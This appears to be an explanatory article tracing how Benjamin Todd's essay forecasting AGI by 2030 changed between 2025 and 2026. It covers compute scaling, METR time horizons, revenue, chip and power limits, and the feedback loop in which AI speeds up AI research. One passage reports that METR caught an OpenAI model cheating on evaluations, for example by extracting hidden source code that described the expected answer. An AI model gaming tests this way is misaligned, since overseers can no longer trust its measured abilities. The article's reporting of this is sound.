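# Benjamin Todd's "The case for AGI by 2030" and how his forecast changed

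## Who Benjamin Todd is, what he published and what changed his mind

"The case for AGI by 2030" is an article by Benjamin Todd on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Todd uses "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as humans at most cognitive tasks. He cofounded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He published the article on the charity's website in March 2025 and rewrote it in October 2026. The current version is titled *Will we have AGI by 2030?*.

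In discussions of AI, a person's "timelines" are their estimate of when AGI, or AI with comparable effects, will arrive. Todd, who calls himself a non-expert, writes about timelines by putting together what specialists have found. The article also has a practical purpose, since the charity offers its readers one-to-one help with moving into work on the risks of AI. It says it has already helped more than 1,000 people do so.

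These systems are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of data, mostly text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. A company that doubles its calculations and halves the number it needs for a given result therefore has four times the effective compute. Test-time compute is the number of calculations a trained model does while working on a question. Agent scaffolding is software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop of planning and acting, so that it can carry out long tasks. A model with this scaffolding is called an agent.

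Todd argues that computing power and algorithms have driven recent progress and will probably keep improving quickly until at least 2028. If AI's abilities follow their trends that far, AI will reason better than people and finish projects of several weeks on its own. Such systems might well count as AGI, but Todd thinks the exact line is arbitrary and prefers to forecast when AI can contribute to AI research. That could start an algorithmic feedback loop (or "recursive self-improvement"), in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds it up further. Todd argues that investment and the number of researchers cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI can contribute to AI research by about then or progress slows.

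### The article and its later versions

Todd (2025) first set out this argument in *The case for AGI by 2030*, published on 21 March 2025. The same day he published *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), a companion review of other people's forecasts. Both were part of a new guide to careers that help AGI go well, and his Substack newsletter carried a summary of the guide's main messages the next day.

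Todd posted the main article on Substack on 6 April. The same month, he posted it on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, where people have long argued about AI risk. He told LessWrong readers that he had spent a couple of weeks on it and wanted it to be more balanced than *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay arguing for short timelines, but still easy to follow. A narrated podcast version, *The Case for AGI by 2030*, came out in May. In its introduction, Todd says he does not think AGI by 2030 is guaranteed, only that there is a surprisingly good argument for it.

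The October 2026 revision keeps the structure and many of the original paragraphs, with newer figures and a question for a title. Two of the changes affect any comparison between the versions. In March 2025, Todd described AGI roughly as AI that matches human performance at most knowledge work. In the recording, "most" became "almost all", and the revised text on 80,000 Hours describes a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is much harder to achieve. The date in the opening question also changed. The first version had 2030 in its title but opened with the question of whether AGI could arrive by 2028, the year to which Todd extended his trends. In the recording and the revision, the question is about 2030.

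He also withdrew a piece of evidence he had cited in the first version, a paper reporting that an AI tool had made top materials scientists 80 per cent more productive. MIT later investigated the paper and said it had no confidence in the data, as he notes in the revised version.

Later that month, Todd (2026) reviewed his own record in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that he had expected too little progress. Many readers had accused him of falling for the hype of AI company bosses.

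### From "very unlikely" to a serious possibility

Todd has written about AGI since 2014, when he recalls thinking it very unlikely to arrive within five years. Neither the article nor the retrospective gives a probability or date he held before 2025, and the first formal forecasts he mentions are from August 2025, when he joined LEAP, a panel that makes predictions about AI. The size of his shift therefore can't be measured exactly, but its direction is clear enough, and his Substack posts from December 2024 to April 2025 show which evidence he took up and when.

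In the earliest of these posts on AGI, *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, dated 22 December 2024, Todd (2024) considers what to do if it arrives in just a couple of years. He recommends getting to know well-informed people and building up savings, since he predicts that wages would collapse. He also suggests long-term fixed-rate debt, citizenship of the United States or a close ally, and a safe place to live outside the big cities. He advises starting with anything time-sensitive, such as a planned migration. He chose steps that would be useful even if AGI turned out to be far off, so the post is evidence that he took an arrival within a few years seriously enough to plan for it, but not that he expected it. He was still discussing much the same preparations in August 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025).

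By that December, developers had released reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in autumn 2024. Todd judged o1 largely by GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but outsiders can't, even with half an hour to search Google. OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023, but o1 got 70 per cent right, about level with the PhDs, and in December 2024 its successor, o3, scored higher than they did. OpenAI also announced that o3 could solve 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best model in Epoch's own earlier tests had solved 2 per cent.

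The FrontierMath figure was less reliable than the GPQA one. OpenAI had been somewhat involved in creating the benchmark, which caused a controversy, and in the recording Todd adds that the company had tested o3 with better scaffolding than the version it later released. He still expected the basic point, a large jump over earlier models, to hold. It did, and by September 2026 AI had reached 94 per cent on the benchmark.

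Todd took the results as evidence against the common view that language models only repeat their training data, since neither the answers to such questions nor the reasoning behind them was on the internet. But he did not yet conclude that models would soon make discoveries. In his retrospective, he recalls thinking there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing something really new. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so he should have changed his mind more on this point in response to the 2024 evidence.

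In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that reproduced many of o1's results. Todd cared more about how simple the method was than about the company being Chinese, which was the focus of most news coverage. DeepSeek had used something close to the most basic version of reinforcement learning, and he estimated that the computing for that stage cost only about $1 million. If such a cheap, simple version worked, the richest companies could try the same thing with a thousand times the money. R1 also displayed its whole chain of reasoning, so users could see where it compared several hypotheses and where it went back to correct a mistake.

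Todd brought all this together on 12 February 2025 in *Teaching AI to reason: this year's most important story*, after posts on how fast robot production could grow and on critics who judge AI by outdated models. The February post comes closest to a dated forecast in this early series. He thought it quite likely that within two years AI agents would outperform humans at coding tasks that take several hours and answer research-level questions in maths and science. He wrote that AGI could also come in two years by the same route, but would most likely take longer because AI was still unreliable, perceived the world poorly and had no body.

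Much of the later article is already there, including the focus on AI research. Todd argued that AI research is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because it happens on computers, has measurable results and depends heavily on software engineering. As evidence he cited RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It consists of seven difficult tasks in AI research engineering, such as fine-tuning a model or predicting the result of an experiment. Near the end of 2024, agents built on o1 and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than human experts when both had two hours. With more time, the humans won because they kept improving after the agents had stopped. Still, six months earlier AI had kept up with the experts only at about 30 minutes. Todd says this was the 2024 result most likely to make the forecasters he follows shorten their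 timelines.

METR gave Todd a longer trend in March 2025, when it combined RE-Bench with about 100 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and some quick computer tasks. It sorted the tasks by how long they take human experts and, for each AI model, found the longest tasks the model completed more than half the time. The time those tasks take experts is the model's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. This was a few seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, a few minutes for GPT-4 and just under an hour for o1. On 20 March Todd called the resulting chart perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines. If the trend held, models would complete half of all multi-week tasks by late 2028 and half of all multi-month projects two years after that. He thought the trend was more likely than not to last until 2028.

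For Todd, the chart also explained why AI could beat PhDs on science questions yet had automated so little work, which had made short timelines hard to believe. He argues that jobs consist mostly of longer and vaguer tasks than exam questions. For example, someone who wants a shelf put up has to decide where it goes, choose a design, hire a contractor, agree a price and check the result, and the AI of early 2025 was very bad at every part of that.

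Todd also saw a weakness in the chart. Benchmarks under-represent messy tasks, meaning work that is ill-defined, depends on much context and has no quick test of success, because a benchmark needs a way to mark the answers. METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. That is encouraging for Todd's view, but even the messiest tasks in the set were far less messy than original research. He also acknowledged that reinforcement learning might work for one-hour tasks but not for much longer ones, where success is harder to reward. A single time horizon is also a considerable simplification, since AI still failed at some computer tasks that people can do almost instantly.

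The time-horizon post appeared five weeks after the post on reasoning and one day before the main article. This timing suggests that the reasoning models and RE-Bench had already persuaded Todd that AGI might be close, and that METR's chart then gave him a trend he could extend to a specific year. Progress had accelerated in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his estimates fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He now says this is a big reason they were too low.

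Expert opinion played a smaller part. Todd posted his review of forecasts on Substack on 9 April 2025, and it also appears on 80,000 Hours as *Shrinking AGI timelines*. He began by complaining that there are no real experts on the question, only groups with different weaknesses. He compared five groups: the heads of AI companies; AI researchers, thousands of whom Katja Grace had surveyed; users of the forecasting site Metaculus; 33 "superforecasters", who had an excellent record of predicting political events; and Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely.

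| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Todd's main reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentives to hype; too optimistic in the past |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 | A definition that demands robotics but leaves out long projects |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | A membership with a special interest in AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | Inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
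| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Little knowledge of AI; forecasts from before ChatGPT |

The groups did not all define AGI the same way, so their dates are only loosely comparable. Even within one survey, the wording of a question could change the answers enormously. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20 per cent chance that all occupations would be automated by 2079. Yet occupations, as Todd points out, are just bundles of tasks.

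He was more impressed that the forecasts were getting shorter. The typical Metaculus forecast had gone from 50 years away in 2020 to about five, and the researchers' median came 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Todd says every group had shortened its estimates, though 80,000 Hours reports only one survey of the superforecasters. He concluded that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many of them expect it much later. This kept him from dismissing the idea but didn't settle it, and he preferred to work from the bottom up, asking what makes AI better and how long each cause can last.

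## The four drivers of progress and what Todd projected from them

Developers have turned more computing power and better algorithms into better models in four main ways, which Todd calls drivers: they pretrain larger models, teach them to reason through reinforcement learning, let them think for longer, and build scaffolding that turns them into agents.

### Pretraining

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the network predicts the missing part of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. More training compute allows more parameters and data, and every tenfold increase in compute has brought a steady gain on many benchmarks. Todd thinks this scaling was the main reason for the leap from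 GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4.

Training compute has been growing more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold every two years, so the same compute goes about three times further each year. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by about 12 a year. Over five years, that is a factor of about 250,000 (12⁵), or about 320,000 if the yearly gain from algorithms isn't rounded to three.

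Todd puts the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at 300,000 times, and he thought another leap of that size was possible by about 2028. That leap would combine about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute with algorithms 300 times more efficient. But GPT-2 and GPT-4 came out only four years apart, and growth of 12 times a year gives about 21,000 over four years, so the trend alone doesn't account for his figure. The growth rates are also slightly uncertain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives Epoch's estimates as 3.6 times a year for compute and 3.0 for algorithms, or 10.7 combined. That small difference from 12 lowers the five-year total to about 140,000.

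Pretraining has since grown more slowly than Todd expected, because companies found that reinforcement learning gave them more for their money. But pretraining still works. Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model, was well ahead of the trend on a composite of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, reports a rumour that Mythos is about five times the size of Anthropic's previous models. By Anthropic's own index, Mythos brought six months of progress in three months, and then the pace returned to normal. Wiblin expects similar jumps whenever a company can afford to train a model larger than any before it.

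### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

After pretraining alone, a model often produces nonsense because it imitates the internet. Developers first made these models useful by asking people to rate their answers and reinforcing the answers they liked. To teach reasoning, developers instead give the model problems with verifiable answers and have it write out a chain of reasoning. If the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. Before 2023 this didn't seem to work, because the models made so many mistakes in their reasoning that they rarely reached a right answer to learn from.

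The method also helps with the limited supply of text for training. A model can attempt 100,000 maths problems, and developers can train the next model on only the correct solutions. That model solves harder problems, and its solutions provide more training data. Although models generate this data themselves, checking each answer adds information that the model didn't have.

In March 2025 Todd guessed that effective compute for reinforcement learning might grow 40,000-fold by 2028. His range was 400 to 400,000, so the estimate supports little more than a prediction of large growth. Much of the easy growth has now happened, because reinforcement learning has gone from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half. From here, it can't grow much faster than total training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026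 or 2027 for this reason.

Better reasoning also made it worthwhile to let models think for longer. GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute, and o1 for about an hour, or 10,000 tokens (pieces of words). OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer than normal. A model can also try a problem 1,000 times and pick the most common answer. Todd estimates that someone willing to pay 100,000 times the usual price could get abilities that would otherwise be two years away.

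In 2026, AI models solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, after producing more than 100 billion tokens. Todd equates this to about a thousand years of human thought. At 10,000 tokens an hour, 100 billion tokens would take about 1,140 years of continuous thought, but at the faster rate in his footnote, 300 tokens a minute, they would take about 630.

Developers can then train a new model to immediately give the answers that the previous model reached through longer reasoning, and let the new model reason for longer too. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go within days through essentially this process.

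### Agents and the search for a fifth driver

An agent works in a loop. The user sets a goal, and the model makes a plan and takes an action with its tools, such as running a program or opening a web page. The scaffolding adds the result to the agent's memory, the model revises its plan, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gives up.

Small differences in an agent's reliability at each step greatly affect its chance of finishing a task. Even booking a hotel takes tens of steps. If an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of getting 20 right in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 82 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, the agent has the same 82 per cent chance of getting 200 steps right, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks about ten times as long. Todd therefore expects agents to go quite suddenly from useless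 to useful at many tasks.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the task. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but some of their failures aren't random. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on GPT-5 with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group.

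OpenAI had called 2025 the "year of agents", and by the end of the year people were mocking the phrase. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he tried the newest ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin credits Claude Opus 4.5 with the change. He found that more data and compute, rather than a new idea, had made mistakes at each step rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was finally quicker than doing it yourself. This fits the reliability arithmetic very well.

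In the revised article, Todd adds a fifth heading for drivers that don't exist yet, an idea the 2025 version mentioned only briefly. A new driver has appeared every one or two years, and he expects at least one more by 2030. When a method starts to yield smaller gains, researchers notice and look for another. They are now trying to make models that can learn from small amounts of data and keep learning after training. This prediction is the most speculative part of his account, because it rests on only a few past cases and nobody knows how much the next driver will add.

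### Projecting the time horizon and revenue

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the paper behind METR's chart, puts the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes in early 2025. The horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since, or every three and a half by the LessWrong post's estimate. A projection that starts from one hour in March 2025 covers 45 months by the end of 2028.

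| Doubling time | Doublings in 45 months | Time horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 | 86 hours, or about two working weeks |
| 4 months | 11.3 | 2,400 hours, or just over a working year |
| 3.5 months | 12.9 | 7,400 hours, or nearly four working years |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the projection 28 times larger. Todd's 2025 projection of several weeks is near the bottom of the range.

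These figures are for a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for most jobs. At 80 per cent, 80,000 Hours gives a horizon of only three hours in September 2026. Todd extrapolates this to month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month of 160 hours in August 2028, consistent with his projection. Doubling every seven months would delay that to January 2030.

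His other extrapolation uses revenue, since companies are unlikely to keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. Frontier AI companies now earn about $100 billion a year. Todd thinks systems earning $10 trillion would probably be close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most remote work, though he admits this threshold is only an order-of-magnitude guess. To reach it, revenue would have to grow 100-fold. If revenue tripled each year, that would take 4.2 years, until late 2030. At 5.5x a year, the rate so far in 2026, it would take 2.7 years, until mid-2029. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take until 2033.

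Growth accelerated from 3x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025, but such rates can't last indefinitely. Wiblin points out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did over a few months in early 2026, it would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028.

### How the 2025 projections turned out

Todd published several projections in March 2025 that are specific enough to check.

| Projection | Due | Result by autumn 2026 |
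|---|---|---|
| A time horizon of 6 hours | End of 2026 | Over 16 hours at 50% success; about 3 hours at 80% |
| A FrontierMath score between 50% and saturation | End of 2026 | Saturated by September 2026 |
| Models that can think for the equivalent of a month | Early 2027 | The equivalent of centuries, on one maths problem |
| A base model with 500 times GPT-4's effective compute | Early 2027 | Slower growth in pretraining than he expected |

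The six-hour projection started from 30 minutes at the end of 2024, which implies a doubling every 6.7 months, almost exactly the old trend. Doubling every four months would have given 32 hours.

Nobody can say precisely how far past six hours the models have got. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating.

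Todd was less accurate about mathematics when he made a formal forecast. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and 97 per cent for 2030, which was more cautious than his range from March. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the score at 40.7 per cent by the end of 2025, a year before the date of his first prediction. The median forecaster in the survey it reviews had predicted 40 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98 per cent on Tier 4, a harder set of problems.

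He had also suggested that the next leap might let AI answer unsolved scientific questions. By September 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics.

The paper on materials scientists, which Todd had used as evidence about science, did not hold up. A commenter on the EA Forum who knew the field pointed out that the paper's AI tool was a specialised system for generating candidate materials, not a language model, and that the paper had found no clear benefit for weaker researchers. The reported gains were also smaller at later stages, at about 40 per cent more patents and 20 per cent more prototypes. Todd replied that those gains still sounded meaningful, and that helping even the best researchers made the tool more impressive.

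Both accepted the numbers without questioning them. When MIT later asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion, Todd removed the claim and explained why in a footnote. His projections never depended on the study, but it had been his main example of AI making working scientists more productive.

### Will AI stay bad at messy tasks?

AI's greatest successes have come in maths and coding, where a computer can often check the result. Todd thinks the strongest objection is that AI will become superhuman at such work, but most knowledge jobs consist largely of messy tasks that are missing from the pretraining data and hard to teach with reinforcement learning. AI might therefore remain an extremely clever tool while humans do the parts that slow everything else down.

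Suppose a software engineer spends half their time coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, 100 hours of work takes 55, so the engineer is 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, their productivity would only double.

In 2025 Todd's main example of a messy task was having new research insights. He has since dropped it, which makes sense after the results in mathematics. But those results don't fully answer the objection, because people can check a proof once it's found, while a company may not know for years whether its strategy was good.

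Readers of the original EA Forum post doubted that benchmarks measured general ability at all. One cited the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, where experts graded full proofs by leading models and no model scored above 5 per cent. Todd replied that the test had left out o3, the strongest model, and that writing a proof was different from getting the right number. He added that Gemini 2.5 had since scored about 20 per cent. Another reader cited ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which ordinary people averaged 60 per cent and every AI model scored below 5 per cent. Both examples are now out of date, since AI solves open mathematical problems and OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2.

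The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the objection more specific, arguing that AI can't learn most jobs without continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as an employee does. He thinks continual learning probably requires a major breakthrough. Todd thinks that more pretraining and the ability to take in more text at once might be enough. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning, yet coding agents still became useful. But that only shows that AI can do well-specified projects without it, and Patel's claim is about whole jobs.

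Todd's main reply to the general objection is that AI is improving quickly at messy tasks too, though from a lower starting point. Besides METR's finding on its messier tasks, he cites GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40 per cent of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time. But the later graders were AI models. The tasks also come with clear instructions, so GDPval leaves out much of what makes a job messy.

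AI does much worse when it has to run something. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which models manage a vending machine, their final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of month-long office projects, even Fable 5 met every requirement only about 3 per cent of the time.

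The newest results are similar. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. However, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

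So AI is clearly worse at messy work. Todd's forecast depends on whether it is catching up, and Wiblin thinks no existing evaluation can determine this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons, including some that Todd had posted, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

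A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. If AI's horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach the extrapolated level 20 months late, or about three years late if it doubled every seven months. But both calculations assume that the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

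## Why Todd singles out the years around 2030, and how likely he thinks AGI is

Todd thinks the trends in time horizons and revenue can't last much beyond 2030 without help from AI itself. Companies have sustained these trends by using exponentially more compute and hiring ever more researchers. The total compute available for AI now triples every year, and the world will eventually run short of chips, electricity or people.

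He therefore rejects the assumption that AGI is about equally likely to arrive in any five-year period. A discovery is most likely when the inputs are growing fastest, as they are now. Between about 2028 and 2032, either AI earns enough to pay for its own training and takes over part of the research, or progress slows and the chance of AGI in each later year falls. This is a reason to think AGI is most likely to arrive in the next few years, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

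### Money, chips, electricity and researchers

Todd is less worried about funding than he was. In March 2025 he estimated that companies could afford a $10 billion training run, but that the next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars, like another Apollo Program, and the one after that would take trillions. In the October 2026 version on 80,000 Hours, he still expects that trillions will be needed eventually, but thinks AI could be earning that much within one to three years. AI revenue is still well below that. Wiblin estimated in July 2026 that the industry was investing about $600 billion that year and would need roughly the same amount in annual revenue to earn a good return. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of just over $200 billion a year by December.

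Todd worries more about chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips. In March 2025 it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones, and Todd thought it could comfortably make five times as many AI chips. By October 2026 AI chips took up about half of that capacity, so one more doubling would use up the rest. After that, TSMC would have to build new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML.

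The ASML limit is new in the 2026 version. Citing the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Todd says that even at full capacity, ASML might only make enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30 per cent more efficient each year, compute would grow by 56 per cent a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which Todd rounds to 50 per cent. Compute has recently grown three- to fivefold a year. But TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, so an industry earning trillions could pay for much faster expansion.

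Todd estimates in both versions that if chip sales continue at their current level, AI chips will use at least 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028, and that ten times as many chips would use at least 40 per cent. Sales grew a lot between the two versions, so 4 per cent is probably too low by now. A RAND estimate in his footnotes is 8.4 per cent. Companies could easily pay two or three times as much for power, since it is a small part of the cost of running AI, but they would still have to wait for new power plants.

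Steady progress takes a growing number of researchers because each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would have 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. Not all of them do research, but these figures help explain why Todd expects growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then.

### How much progress would slow

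In March 2025 Todd wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50 per cent a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of 2.5. The 14-year figure is about twice what those growth rates imply. When both triple, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or about 240-fold in 2.5 years. When each grows by 50 per cent, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the same gain takes just under seven years. The 14-year figure would be about right if effective compute itself grew by 50 per cent a year.

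Todd's revised figures are much better. He now estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if compute slowed, and five to seven if the research workforce also slowed dramatically. Effective compute has recently grown 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. If compute grew by only 56 per cent a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled annually, the same gain would take 3.2 years. If growth in algorithmic efficiency also slowed to 50 per cent a year, it would take just under six. The first range extends to five years because a shortage of chips would limit researchers' experiments and so slow algorithmic progress too.

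The further AI is from AGI when a slowdown begins, the longer the slowdown delays AGI. On these figures, if AI in 2030 is two years of progress short of AGI, AGI arrives between 2033 and 2037. If it is six years short, AGI arrives between 2039 and 2051.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

Todd thinks AI could escape these limits mainly through the algorithmic feedback loop, because better algorithms get more out of existing chips. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (February 2026), he wrote that this depends largely on whether doubling research effort on algorithms, while the number of chips stays the same, at least doubles the algorithms' quality.

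Suppose AI researchers take a year to double the total amount of research ever done on algorithms. The next doubling is twice as much work, so they will finish it faster only if the algorithms have become more than twice as good in the meantime. If the algorithms become 2.5 times as good with each doubling, the same chips can run 2.5 times as many AI researchers, who finish the next doubling in less than ten months and the one after that in less than eight. If the algorithms become only 1.6 times as good each time, progress slows down, and the next two doublings take 15 months and almost 19 months.

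Estimates from past research don't settle the question, though Todd thinks there is a good chance that the answer is yes. Even if it is, the loop would eventually run into other limits. He relies on Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, who estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year. Todd's own estimate in the October 2026 article is three to five years of progress in less than one year.

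The main doubt is about compute. Researchers made their past discoveries using more and more chips for their experiments, and a company that automated its staff would still have to divide a limited number of chips among its AI workers. Wiblin points out that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. He thinks replacing them all with AI might make the company's research twice as fast or 20 times as fast, and that nobody knows which.

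Measurements of how much AI already helps are improving but still hard to interpret. In February Todd estimated that AI had raised researchers' productivity by perhaps 3 to 30 per cent. By July, according to Wiblin, Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote 80 per cent of its merged code and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. But coding is only one part of research. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos on choosing a research direction. As judged by AI models, it suggested a better direction than staff had chosen 64 per cent of the time when staff thought they had chosen badly, but only 20 per cent of the time when they thought they had chosen well.

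In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated speedup in coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put the true speedup at about 2 times. They expect AI to be able to replace human coders once the speedup reaches roughly 20 times. To project the date, they assume that the gain above normal speed (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

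The date depends heavily on the starting speedup. A METR study measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from METR's range, the same calculation gives a date between spring 2029 and spring 2030.

Todd also describes a hardware loop, in which AI earns money, companies spend it on more chips, and the chips run more and better AI. He thinks the evidence is stronger for this loop than for the algorithmic one, since revenue already grows faster than compute. But the hardware loop would take years rather than months, and ASML's output directly limits it.

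### Todd's probabilities

Todd has given numbers twice, and in between he described a slower path without giving it one.

| Date | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 50%, but between 30% and 80% depending on the day | AI that can cause transformative effects by around 2030 |
| March 2025 | The other 50% | Slower progress, with AI good at clearly defined tasks but not at long, ill-defined ones |
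| February 2026 | "Quite likely" | A gradual slowdown after 2028, with the algorithmic loop starting in the 2030s |
| October 2026 | 40% | Fast: AI that can cause transformative effects within the next few years |
| October 2026 | 30% | Medium: a slowdown from about 2029, but success before 2036 |
| October 2026 | 30% | Everything else, including a long path on which the world looks fairly normal for decades |

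The drop from 50 to 40 per cent may reflect a change in Todd's scenarios rather than greater doubt. In 2025 he had only two, and he mentioned AGI in the early 2030s as a hybrid of them without giving it a probability. In 2026 he made it a separate scenario. The new numbers assume no major pause in AI development, and he says they can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, which would put the fast scenario anywhere from 15 to 65 per cent.

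The fast and medium scenarios together give a 70 per cent chance of AGI before 2036, consistent with his statement that AGI by 2035 is more likely than not. The medium scenario also weakens the claim that AI must either break through around 2030 or stall, because AGI can arrive a few years into a slowdown.

These figures are not strictly probabilities of AGI. In 2025, Todd suggested that his preferred milestone, AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research, would be reached when researchers with AI are more than twice as productive as those without it. That would be like doubling the workforce, which might be enough to start the loop. He thought AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than people might take longer. He says only that a probability below 10 per cent for AGI itself before 2030 would be overconfident, and that his own is significantly higher.

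Opinion among people who follow AI swung twice between March 2025 and October 2026. In January 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) explained why timelines had become longer. Training on maths and code hadn't made models much better at tasks like booking a flight, and more than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, which is expensive to repeat. Over 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

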